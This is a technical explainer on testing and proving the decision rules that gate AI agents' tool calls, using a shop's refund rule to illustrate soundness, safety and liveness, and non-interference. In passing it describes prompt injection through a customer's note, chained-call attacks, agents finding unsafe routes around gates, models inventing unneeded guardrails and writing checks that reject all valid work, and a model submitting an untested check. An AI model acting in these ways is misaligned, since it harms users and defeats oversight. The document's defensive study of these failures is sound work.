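# Testing and proving learned decision rules in AI agents: what each check establishes

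## Learned decision rules and what it means for one to be correct

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text. When that text contains a tool call (the name of a function and the arguments to run it with), the software runs the function, which might look up an order, change a booking or pay a refund. Businesses have policies about such actions, and the obvious way to apply one is to paste it into the model's instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this on a public benchmark of simulated airline customer service. On a strict reading of the policy, an agent running on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters broke it in 66.3% of the tool calls that changed anything. Stronger models may well do better, but with instructions alone, nothing stops the software from carrying out a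 bad decision.

A gate is a separate program that applies rules to each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks the action before it runs. In NOMOS, the gate is a single function, CHECK(tool, args, facts), which returns "allow" or "block" plus the name of the rule responsible. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells another gate and announced its general release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). That gate sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits.

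A gate often applies a learned decision rule, which is an executable condition, induced from data or written by a language model, that decides whether an agent may take an action or which action it takes. In a gate, the rule is a function that takes a record and returns allow or block. A record is a fixed list of fields with fixed types, such as a number of days, a sum in dollars, or a yes or no. No language model runs inside the function, so the same record always gets the same verdict. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a proof about the rule, far more so than for one about the model that proposes the actions.

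### Where the rules come from

Many rules start as policy text that a language model compiles into code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a service that takes a developer's plain-English description of a rule and generates candidate rules in Cedar, a small language for authorization. NOMOS takes a whole policy document as input. A compiled rule can look fine and still be badly wrong. One telecom policy told the agent always to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS compiled this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

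Other rules are learned from traces, which are recorded sequences of an agent's actions, their arguments and their results. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent during a trial period in which everyone uses it properly. For each tool, it takes the range of numbers that occurred and generalizes the texts into patterns. It then treats anything outside those bounds as a violation. The quality of the rules depends on the sample. The pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text when learned from 10 recorded runs, but was much narrower with 60. Even the rules from 60 runs missed 2 of 20 deliberately bad cases and blocked 8 of 80 legitimate ones.

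*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also learns from traces, but it starts with rules that experts wrote and uses traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Its program edits the rules to match the labels as closely as it can. A typical rule blocks destructive file commands unless the target is a temporary file. Each label covers a whole session, so the program has to work out which action made the session unsafe.

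Patches are rules that a person or a model adds after a failure. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes a method that compares an agent's failed trace with a correct trace for the same request, drafts a rule from each failure and prunes the drafts to a compact set. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports reducing 461 recorded failures of coding agents to 15 guardrails, but these are guidance for the model to read, and a gate could not run them as written.

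Patching presupposes a failure to fix. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave five language models the logs of a simple board game in which every move was legal, and asked which guards to switch on. The models switched on a guard against breaking a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs when the logs contained a harmless repetition, and in 0 of 60 when the logs were featureless. One model accounts for 11 of the 15, so the result is not a base rate for language models in general. But the invented guard would pass the usual acceptance test for a patch, which is whether the failures stopped, because there were no failures before or after it was added.

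### A refund rule with an error in it

For example, an online shop might have an agent that can issue refunds. Each proposed refund comes with a record of four fields: days since delivery (0 to 365), amount (1 to 1,000 whole dollars), whether the customer is a member, and whether the order was delivered. There are 366 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 1,464,000 possible records.

The shop also has a specification, a precise statement of what the rule ought to do, written separately from the rule. (If someone derives the specification from the rule, comparing the two teaches nothing.) Call it P:

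$$P = \text{delivered} \wedge \text{days} \le 30 \wedge \big(\text{amount} \le 200 \vee (\text{member} \wedge \text{amount} \le 500)\big)$$

So anyone can get up to 200 dollars back within 30 days of delivery, and members can get up to 500. The learned rule R is nearly the same:

$$R = \text{delivered} \wedge \text{days} \le 30 \wedge (\text{amount} \le 200 \vee \text{member})$$

R is missing the 500-dollar limit for members. Any of the usual sources could have produced this error. A language model might have dropped half a sentence when compiling the policy. The traces might have contained many approved refunds to members but no requests above 500 dollars, so the data would show no limit. Or someone might have hastily exempted members from the limit after one complained that the agent had refused a 350-dollar refund.

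The two formulas disagree exactly when the order was delivered, the customer is a member, the day is from 0 to 30 (31 values), and the amount is from 501 to 1,000 (500 values). R is therefore wrong on 31 × 500 = 15,500 records, or about 1.06% of the total.

A rule is sound if it never allows an action its specification forbids, meaning that R(x) implies P(x) for every record x. It is fully permissive if it never blocks an action its specification allows, which is the converse, that P(x) implies R(x). R is fully permissive because it allows all 21,700 records that P allows, but it is not sound because it also allows 15,500 records that P forbids.

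The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, draws the same distinction for tools that analyse programs, using "complete" instead of "fully permissive". He points out that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a bank that declines every card payment lets no fraud through. He also insists that both words depend on a prior decision about which cases count as violations. A bank that declines an honest purchase is merely incomplete if the violation is fraud, but it is unsound if the violation is leaving a customer with good credit unable to pay. A claim that a rule is sound therefore needs to name the specification.

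### Soundness as a score

Some engineers use "soundness" for a measured rate, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, presents Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that translates a company's policy into logic and checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from it. The paper reports soundness above 99%, defined as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. In its most cautious configuration, the service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved only 14.9% of the answers that should have been approved.

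An and colleagues are open about this. They note that their measure rewards abstention, and they chose it because their customers ask how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. Fair enough for that purpose. It is still a different thing from soundness in the logical sense, which a single wrong approval destroys. The refund rule shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Sound in the logical sense | "Soundness" as a rate | Approvals that are right | Deserving cases approved |
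|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule R, each record counted once | 37,200 | 15,500 | no | 98.9% | 58.3% | 100% |
| A rule that blocks every refund | 0 | 0 | yes | 100% | – | 0% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, 1,689 decisions | 179 | 10 | no | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |

R almost reaches the 99% target set by An and colleagues, even though it should block more than four in ten of the records it allows. The rate is high mainly because P forbids nearly everything. Only 1.5% of the possible records qualify for a refund, so most of the denominator consists of cases that R could hardly get wrong. Meyer also offers a graded version of soundness, but he divides right approvals by all approvals, which gives R 58.3%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a soundness percentage.

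### What a test settles and what a proof settles

An empirical soundness check is any check that runs the rule on a finite set of cases and looks for wrong or suspicious behaviour. Formal verification uses a solver, model checker or proof assistant (programs that find or check mathematical arguments) to prove that a property holds in every case the model covers. "Model" here means a mathematical description of the possible cases, not a language model. For the refund rule, the model consists of the 1,464,000 records and the two formulas.

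Suppose a tester tries R on a 150-dollar order that is 12 days old and has been delivered to a non-member. R and P both allow the refund, so the test passes. This shows that R is right about this record, but not that it is right about a member who wants 750 dollars. A thousand further passes show that R is right about at most a thousand further records. If the tester drew the cases suitably, they also support an estimate of how often R errs, but even a low estimate doesn't show that R never errs. Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can be very effective at showing that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

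The tester next tries the member's 750-dollar request, again 12 days after delivery. R allows the refund, but P forbids it. This record is a counterexample, a concrete case on which the rule violates the property. A single counterexample refutes the claim that R is sound, even if the rule had passed a thousand tests or had a supposed proof. If there was a supposed proof, either it contains a mistake or the case lies outside its model. For example, a proof about amounts up to 1,000 dollars does not cover a request for 1,200.

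Dijkstra's line has an exception that covers the refund rule. As the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, when a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. An ordinary computer can run P and R on all 1,464,000 records very quickly, and if they agreed on every record, that run would be a proof. The logical difference between testing and proof is therefore coverage, and running code can in principle cover every case, though it seldom does in practice. Adding one free-text field to the record, such as the customer's reason for returning the goods, would make far too many records to try. Solvers avoid this problem by reasoning about the formulas instead of trying the cases.

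Papers sometimes describe empirical checks in the language of formal proof. In AutoSpec, a "counterexample" is a labelled trace on which the rule disagrees with the human label, and to "verify" an edited rule is to score it on the labelled traces and keep it if the score improves. Ma and colleagues had 291 traces. A rule verified in this sense has done well on an empirical soundness check, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove anything about the next trace.

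### Four links between a policy and a safe decision

Even if someone repairs R and proves the new version equivalent to P, the shop's agent could still pay refunds that it should not. The proof establishes only that the rule matches the specification. For the decisions to be right, the specification must also match the written policy, the facts that the rule reads must be true, and every action must go through the gate. Each of these three conditions can fail independently, and a stronger proof would not check any of them.

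The match between policy and specification is the hardest to check, because one side of it is ordinary prose. P applies its limits to each refund separately. If the shop's managers meant them to apply to each order, then a member who collects 400 dollars twice on one order has beaten the policy while satisfying P both times. Real policies are full of such gaps. An and colleagues formalized an airline's refund rules and came across a sentence offering a possible refund when departure slips by at least five hours. It does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight anyway still qualifies. Settling questions of this kind took several person-hours. On a small suite of 62 test statements, the repaired version cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0, and the share of deserving answers that it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. (About a third of those tests played no part in the repair,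 so the improvement is suggestive and no more.)

Yu and colleagues' figure for policy-breaking calls drops from 66.3% to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of a single clause, the one about customer confirmation. The agent's behaviour is identical in both counts.

Language models do not reliably close this gap either. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, and models tend to get the syntax right even when the meaning is wrong. These figures may not last, since Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating. The problem of well-formed mistranslations will last longer, because a solver accepts them without an error and then proves results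 about the wrong statement.

Even a perfect rule can read a false record. The standard remedy is to rely on trusted facts, which are values that come from infrastructure and that the agent cannot write. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives an example of what happens otherwise. Suppose an agent must not set a field named customer_consent_logged to true without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent writes the field, a program that reads it can confirm only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. NOMOS deals with this by admitting facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages.

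In the refund record, the delivery fields should come from the carrier or the order database, and membership from the account system. The agent writes the amount itself, which is harmless as long as the payment tool pays out exactly the amount that the gate checked, because the amount is then the proposed action itself rather than a claim about the world. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes rules that mix these two kinds of value. A customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call and the rule only restricts it.

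Finally, a gate can only stop actions that pass through it. In computer security, the requirement that every access be checked is called complete mediation. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and applies it to agents that use tools. AWS promises enforcement for all tool traffic routed through the gateway. If the shop's agent can also reach the payment provider through a general-purpose command line, or issue store credit with a tool not connected to the gate, the gate can't enforce the refund rule on those payments, however good the rule's proof is.

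## Stating the property an agent's decisions must have

The specification P applies to one refund at a time, so it cannot express some requirements a shop may have. For example, the shop may want the agent to look up an order before refunding it, or to ignore instructions hidden in a customer's email. Someone has to state these requirements separately, and the form of each statement determines what kind of test or proof could show whether the agent meets it.

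Most such requirements concern traces. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for verifying the plans of AI agents, writes a trace as

$$\sigma = \langle (a_1, x_1, r_1), \ldots, (a_k, x_k, r_k) \rangle$$

where $a_i$ is the i-th tool that the agent calls, $x_i$ are the arguments and $r_i$ is the result. A specification is then a logical formula that holds or fails on σ. Every call must also meet the precondition of its tool, such as a payment tool's demand for a positive amount.

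A single finite run of the agent can refute some properties, and a tester who finds such a run has proved a violation. With other properties, the shop could keep logs forever without recording a definite violation.

### Properties of the rules alone

Soundness and full permissiveness are the simplest cases because a single record can refute either one, as the member's 750-dollar request did for the soundness of R. Suppose the shop repairs R by capping every refund at 200 dollars. The new rule is sound, but it blocks a member's 350-dollar refund on day 12, which P allows. A log reveals this only if it includes blocked proposals, since a list of completed payments looks the same whether the gate blocked a refund or the agent never proposed it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends full permissiveness to whole sequences of proposals, calling a gate "transparent" if it never blocks or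 alters anything in a sequence that complies from start to finish.

A gate usually applies several rules, and these can contradict each other or leave gaps. If rule j has condition $c_j$ and verdict $v_j$, the rules are free of conflict when

$$\forall x, j, k:\ c_j(x) \wedge c_k(x) \Rightarrow v_j = v_k$$

and they cover every case when ∀x ∃j: $c_j(x)$. Again, one record refutes either property. Say the shop notices the missing limit and adds a rule that blocks any refund above 500 dollars, but leaves R in place as a rule that allows. The member's 750-dollar request now triggers both. If blocks override allows, the two rules together are equivalent to P and the conflict does no harm. If the gate instead stops at the first rule that matches, and R comes first, the repair has no effect on this request.

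Gaps tend to appear at boundaries. If one rule for non-members allows refunds below 200 dollars and another blocks refunds above 200, neither covers a refund of exactly 200. A default verdict fills every gap, but blocking by default, as Amazon's gate does, is wrong here because P allows a refund of 200 dollars.

Rules can also deadlock the agent, meaning that they leave it with unfinished work and no permitted action. The property to require is

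$$\forall s \text{ reachable}:\ \text{done}(s) \vee \exists a:\ \text{allowed}(s, a)$$

where s is a state of the agent and its surroundings. Imagine that the gate permits a refund only after the customer has confirmed the amount, and permits messages to the customer only after a refund has gone through (so that the agent can't promise money it hasn't paid). Both rules are sensible on their own. Together they leave the agent unable to ask for the confirmation it needs.

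A finite run refutes deadlock freedom if it ends in a state where the gate refuses every available call. A log that just stops isn't enough, since the agent may have given up. A gate that always permits lookups satisfies deadlock freedom even if the agent looks up the same order forever. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a gate that handles this by separating safe calls from calls that make progress. The gate executes a safe call that makes no progress, but adds advice naming a call that would.

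### Safety and liveness

The standard way to sort properties of runs comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with a finished run repeating its last state forever, and a property Φ as a set of such runs. Φ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin \Phi\ \ \exists i\ \ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{[1..i]}\,\beta \notin \Phi$$

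In words, every run that violates Φ has a point after which no continuation β can repair it. Something bad has happened, and it happened at an identifiable step. Φ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\ \ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in \Phi$$

so that every finite beginning α can still turn out well. One finite run can therefore refute a safety property, and no finite run can refute a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider count deadlock freedom as safety and termination as liveness.

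They also prove that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent only looks things up until it pays the refund, and it does pay" splits into "no other action comes before the payment" and "the payment eventually happens". The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

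Requirements about order and number are safety properties. Write refund$_i$(o) when the i-th call is a refund on order o. The rule that each refund must follow a lookup of the same order is

$$\forall i, o:\ \text{refund}_i(o) \Rightarrow \exists j < i:\ \text{lookup}_j(o)$$

and the rule that each customer consent covers one refund only is

$$\forall i \neq j:\ \text{both calls are refunds} \Rightarrow \text{consent}_i \neq \text{consent}_j$$

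An agent may be required to look before it pays, or to use each consent at most once. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) states requirements of this sort as formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until" and is built on simple tests of tool calls, results, permissions and counters. A single run that violates a requirement refutes the corresponding formula.

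### Ten refunds that each pass

Suppose a non-member's order arrived 12 days ago, and the agent proposes a 200-dollar refund on it ten times. The record is the same each time: 12 days, 200 dollars, not a member, delivered. P allows all ten refunds, and the shop pays out 2,000 dollars.

A version of R proved equivalent to P would also allow all ten. The rule is a function of the record, and the ten records are identical, so it could not block the tenth without blocking the first. The single-use rule for consents doesn't help either if the customer confirms ten times.

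The gate needs to store the total already refunded on the order, s, which starts at 0. It allows a refund only if s + amount ≤ 200, and then adds the amount to s. The first refund passes and brings s to 200. The second would bring it to 400, so the gate blocks it, along with the other eight. This rule provably keeps s within the limit for a run of any length, because s starts below 200 and the gate allows only refunds that keep it at or below 200.

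This proof holds only if the total is a trusted fact from the payment system and the gate checks the total and adds to it in one operation. If the agent sends two requests at the same moment and the gate checks both before it adds either, both pass. A total per order doesn't limit what one person collects over ten orders, so the shop has to decide which total to limit. Ray's running example caps transfers to each recipient on each day, with a trusted clock supplying the date.

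There is some evidence, though from a synthetic task, that agents go wrong in this way. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. An agent running on the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and 0 of 60 with a guard that added up the disclosures. The last guard also blocked none of the harmless control runs. An agent running on a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

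Attackers can produce such sequences on purpose. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the STAC attacks, which chain together calls that each look harmless, succeed more than 90% of the time.

### What a gate can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a single run and stops it when necessary. Whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone, because the monitor never sees any others. If the beginning of a run violates the policy, later steps cannot make the run acceptable, because the run might end before they happen. Any violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never act. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

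A monitor that works by stopping the program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the resource" is a safety property, because a wait of 61 seconds violates it. The monitor cannot enforce this property, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is 60 execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

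Ray proves that a gate acting before an irreversible action can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable histories it can recognize, provided the facts it reads are correct. "Enforce" here requires the gate to be transparent as well as sound, which rules out a gate that blocks everything. The gate must record which orders the agent has looked up to enforce the lookup rule, and keep a running total to enforce the cap.

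More elaborate memory makes the rules harder to analyse in advance. Ray shows that if a policy can use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can decide in general whether the policy ever forbids anything. An algorithm can decide this if counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. Ordinary caps and quotas fit these restrictions, which is a good reason to write them that way.

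### Requests that must eventually be settled

Customers care about whether the agent ever deals with their request:

$$\forall i, o:\ \text{request}_i(o) \Rightarrow \exists j > i:\ \text{settled}_j(o)$$

This is a liveness property. A request that has been open for 90 days might be settled on day 91, so no finite run refutes the formula, and a gate cannot enforce it. In a nearly identical case that Schneider discusses, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stay idle.

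Ray's version is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate cannot take back a payment once it has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks it in the runs where the confirmation would have come. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, study monitors that can suppress and insert actions. Such a monitor can avoid this problem by withholding the payment until the confirmation arrives. That would work for refunds waiting in a nightly batch, but not for instant transfers.

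The shop should replace "eventually" with a deadline, for example that the agent settles each request or hands it to a person within five attempts. This is a safety property, so a single request still open after five attempts refutes it. It can also be proved, because the number of remaining attempts falls each time and can't fall below zero. The proof must assume that the payment provider answers every call; otherwise the agent could wait forever on its first attempt.

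An agent may still fail most of its tasks when a gate reliably blocks bad actions. Dantas and colleagues report one study of customer-service-style tasks in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They think the result needs replication, but it is a strong reason to measure the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation, as well as the share of bad actions blocked.

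### Influence that no single run reveals

The shop also wants untrusted text not to influence payments. In computer security, the requirement that one set of inputs has no effect on certain outputs is called non-interference. If T is the set of all runs the agent can produce, a simple version is

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\ \text{trusted}(t) = \text{trusted}(t') \Rightarrow \text{pay}(t) = \text{pay}(t')$$

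So if two runs agree on everything that ought to matter, the payments must agree as well.

Suppose a customer returns a lamp. In one run, the note in the parcel says that the lamp arrived cracked, and the agent refunds 80 dollars. In another run, every trusted fact is the same, but the note adds that staff have already approved full compensation, and the agent refunds 200 dollars. P allows both refunds. An auditor who sees only the second run cannot tell whether the suspicious note influenced the refund, because the agent might pay 200 dollars in this situation whatever the note says. To rule that out, the auditor needs the first run, where the agent paid 80 dollars when the note didn't mention approval.

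Any run compared with itself has the same trusted inputs and the same payments, so the formula holds. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, and a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm. Pandey and colleagues prove this for agents, and the result holds however intelligent the monitor is.

They also tried it on nine language models, using a scheduling assistant that offered a different meeting slot depending on the confidential reason another slot was busy. The risk here is a secret leaking out rather than bad text getting in, but the formula has the same form. When judging one action at a time, eight of the models never blocked the assistant in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it 3 times, compared with once for a harmless control. When the models were shown both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick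 flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of runs, and it is k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. The formula above is 2-safety. One can prove a k-safety property by running k copies of the system side by side and proving an ordinary safety property of the combination. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes robustness among hyperproperties. Stability under rewording is an example of robustness, since checking it means comparing the verdicts on two wordings.

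Customers' messages have to influence refunds in some way, so the shop must say which parts may count, perhaps the choice of order and the amount requested but not the story around them. Pandey and colleagues include this choice in their definition and concede that it can take substantial human judgment. If the refund agent uses a language model that samples its output, it may also pay different amounts in two identical situations by chance. The requirement must then be that the probabilities of the payments don't depend on the note, and any finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence about whether they do.

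A proof about R doesn't help much here. R reads no free text, so the note can't affect its verdict on a given record. But the note can affect what the agent proposes and for how much.

One practical answer is to enforce a stricter property that can be checked in a single run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as the agent works. Its basic policy allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments derive from trusted data. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack of this kind in the AgentDojo benchmark.

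Applied naively, this policy would forbid the shop's agent from issuing any refund once it had read the customer's note. FIDES loosens this restriction by hiding untrusted text from the main model and letting an isolated model answer a narrow question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, the text can influence the agent by at most one bit, which the shop may decide to accept. For secrets, Costa and colleagues accept a weaker property than full non-interference, because the agent's choice of which tools to call can still leak some information. They regard preventing this leak as too restrictive, since it would mean banning most outward calls after the agent had read anything confidential.

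### A bound on the probability of harm

Sometimes the most a shop can ask for is that harm be rare, for instance that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 ends in a forbidden refund:

$$\Pr(\text{a run contains a forbidden refund}) \le 0.0001$$

Strictly, no finite number of bad runs refutes this bound, because an agent that meets it could have had terrible luck. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar point about mean response time over all runs, where enough quick runs can always offset the slow ones. Fifty bad runs out of 1,000 would still make the claim extremely implausible. The evidence is statistical unless a model checker computes the probability from a mathematical model of the agent's environment.

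The bound must also specify whether it applies to forbidden attempts or to all proposals. If a gate misses each forbidden action independently with probability β, then according to Ray the chance of at least one miss in H forbidden attempts is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With β = 1% and 100 forbidden attempts, the chance is 63%. If only one proposal in 100 is forbidden, the chance over 100 proposals is about 1%. An attacker makes the first case worse, because the independence assumption fails for a fixed rule. For example, R allows the member's 750-dollar refund every time.

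### Which guarantees matter most

For irreversible actions, soundness and the ordering rules matter most, and the gate has to apply them before the action runs. An instant transfer to the wrong customer can't be reversed, whereas a refund that the gate wrongly blocks can still go out the next day. If the agent only issues store credit that the shop can cancel, it makes sense to accept more errors for faster service.

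Average error rates are a poor guide when someone is trying to cheat. R is wrong on only 1.06% of the possible records, but a dishonest member needs just one of those to cheat. The shop needs both guarantees that cover every case and limits on what untrusted text can influence to protect itself against adversaries.

At high volume, even small error rates matter, whether the agent wrongly allows requests or wrongly blocks them. A rule that wrongly blocks 1% of 10,000 legitimate requests a day turns away 100 customers. Totals also matter more at high volume, and a hard cap on daily refunds probably gives the most protection for the effort of all these guarantees. It is easy to state and prove, and it limits the day's loss even if an attacker has taken complete control of the agent.

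### Requirements with no fixed test

Some requirements don't fit any of these formulas. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a rule that "the disclosure is adequate", which no code can settle. It contrasts this with a rule that logs must be kept for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check. One requirement can combine both kinds. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. A program that tries to check both will tend to pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

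If the shop's policy promised refunds for "serious" faults, a proof could establish that the gate never pays a refund until a named employee has recorded the fault as serious, but not that the employee was right. Sorting requirements into those a proof can establish and those it can't is error-prone, and language models often classify the same requirement differently.

| Property | Formula | What refutes it | What could prove it |
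|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action is allowed | ∀x: R(x) ⇒ P(x) | One record | A solver, or a run over every record |
| No permitted action is blocked | ∀x: P(x) ⇒ R(x) | One record | A solver, or a run over every record |
| No two rules conflict | ∀x, j, k: $c_j(x) \wedge c_k(x) \Rightarrow v_j = v_k$ | One record that triggers both rules | A solver, applied to each pair of rules |
| Every case gets a verdict | ∀x ∃j: $c_j(x)$ | One record that no rule covers | A solver, or a default verdict in the gate |
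| No deadlock | ∀s reachable: done(s) ∨ ∃a: allowed(s, a) | One finite run to a state where the gate refuses every call | A model checker that explores all reachable states |
| Lookup before refund | ∀i, o: refund$_i$(o) ⇒ ∃j < i: lookup$_j$(o) | One finite run | An invariant over the gate's memory |
| Each consent used once | ∀i ≠ j, both refunds: consent$_i$ ≠ consent$_j$ | One finite run | An invariant over the gate's memory |
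| Total per order within a limit L | At every step, $s_o \le L$ | One finite run | An invariant over the gate's memory |
| Every request is eventually settled | ∀i, o: request$_i$(o) ⇒ ∃j > i: settled$_j$(o) | No finite run (with a deadline: one finite run) | A quantity that must run out, plus assumptions about the environment |
| Untrusted text does not influence payments | ∀t, t′: trusted(t) = trusted(t′) ⇒ pay(t) = pay(t′) | Two finite runs; only statistical evidence if the agent samples | A safety proof about two copies run side by side |
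| Harm is rare | Pr(harm) ≤ p | No finite set of runs, though a sample can make it implausible | A probabilistic model checker, for a given model of agent and environment |

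## Rejecting trivial and insensitive rules

Checking most of these properties takes a written specification and some effort. The shop can start with a few quick checks, called screens, that need no specification. These can catch a rule that gives every request the same verdict, ignores a field that should matter, changes its verdict when someone rewords the record, leaves the real decision to a language model, or reads facts that the agent can write. A rule that passes every screen can still be badly wrong, and the refund rule R is an example.

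### Rules that always give the same verdict

A trivial rule gives the same verdict on every input, so R is non-trivial if

$$\exists x, y:\ R(x) \neq R(y)$$

One record that a rule allows and one that it blocks are enough to prove that the rule is not trivial. For example, R allows a 150-dollar refund to a non-member 12 days after delivery and blocks the same refund on day 45. Proving that a rule is trivial is harder, because the proof has to cover every input.

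AWS runs a solver on the rules its language model generates. The solver proves whether a rule allows everything, blocks everything or contains an impossible condition, and the model then gets a chance to correct the rule. AWS says this makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but it gives no figures. In one of its examples, a refund rule was meant for gold or platinum customers, but its author wrote "and" instead of "or". No customer belongs to both tiers, so the rule never allows a refund. Another rule allows a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so every order qualifies.

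Without a solver, a tester has to try the rule on some records. Random records are a poor choice because P allows only 21,700 of the 1,464,000 possible records. In a random sample of 36, even a rule identical to P would block every record 58% of the time and look trivial. Picking at least one record that the rule should allow and one that it should block works much better.

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction of a coding agent into a lasting check. The system generates 3 to 9 cases for each check, covering compliance, violation and situations where the rule does not apply. A separate reviewer judges the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the system rejects the check if the reviewer disagrees with any of them. A check that gives the same result for every case cannot pass. If no automated check passes, a correction whose meaning is clear remains as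 written guidance for the agent.

### Generated checks that reject everything

Language models often write checks that reject everything. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task correctly. Unlike a gate, which judges each action before it runs, these programs judge finished work, but they can be trivial in the same way. Each model saw the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks. Yin and colleagues then ran its programs on 4,993 hidden cases across the tasks. There were 1,566 valid solutions, and the other cases contained ordinary errors or deliberate attempts to fool the program.

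Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Most wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every case of their task. Yin and colleagues examined this most closely in a separate batch of 222 programs by GPT-6-astra, which scored best in the main comparison. Depending on the settings, 68 to 75 of these programs rejected every case and produced 93.3% to 95.5% of the batch's wrong rejections. In older records covering nine models, such programs produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the wrong rejections.

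A program that rejects every case in a test suite might still accept some input outside it, so these results don't prove that the programs are trivial. The programs are still wrong, because every suite contains at least one valid solution that they should have accepted.

A program that rejects every solution looks excellent when judged only by the attacks it stops. On the 47 coding tasks, 17 of the 19 models wrote programs that accepted none of the attacks, but the programs from one of those models, GPT-5.1, also accepted none of the valid solutions. Yin and colleagues therefore score a model by adding the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid solutions rejected and subtracting 100. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6-astra scored 62.1.

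Some of the failures come from a single mistaken condition. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions for using that lookup. The model had tried to test the program on a solution that should pass, but it had used up its budget for running code. It noted that the testing was incomplete and submitted the program anyway.

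Yin and colleagues found unjustified conditions of this kind in 16 programs that they inspected by hand. For eight of them, the model never saw its program accept a complete solution. For the other eight, the model saw its program accept complete solutions, but had tested only ones that the mistaken condition happened to allow. The researchers chose these programs because the programs had failed, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. The failures suggest testing a new rule on at least two different acceptable cases.

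A rule can also fail by accepting only the examples its author had in mind. Yin and colleagues required their test suites to expose a program that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. The last requirement matters for rules learned from traces, because a refund rule that had memorized the approved refunds in the traces would be non-trivial and would pass any test that reused those refunds.

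### Fields that should matter and wording that should not

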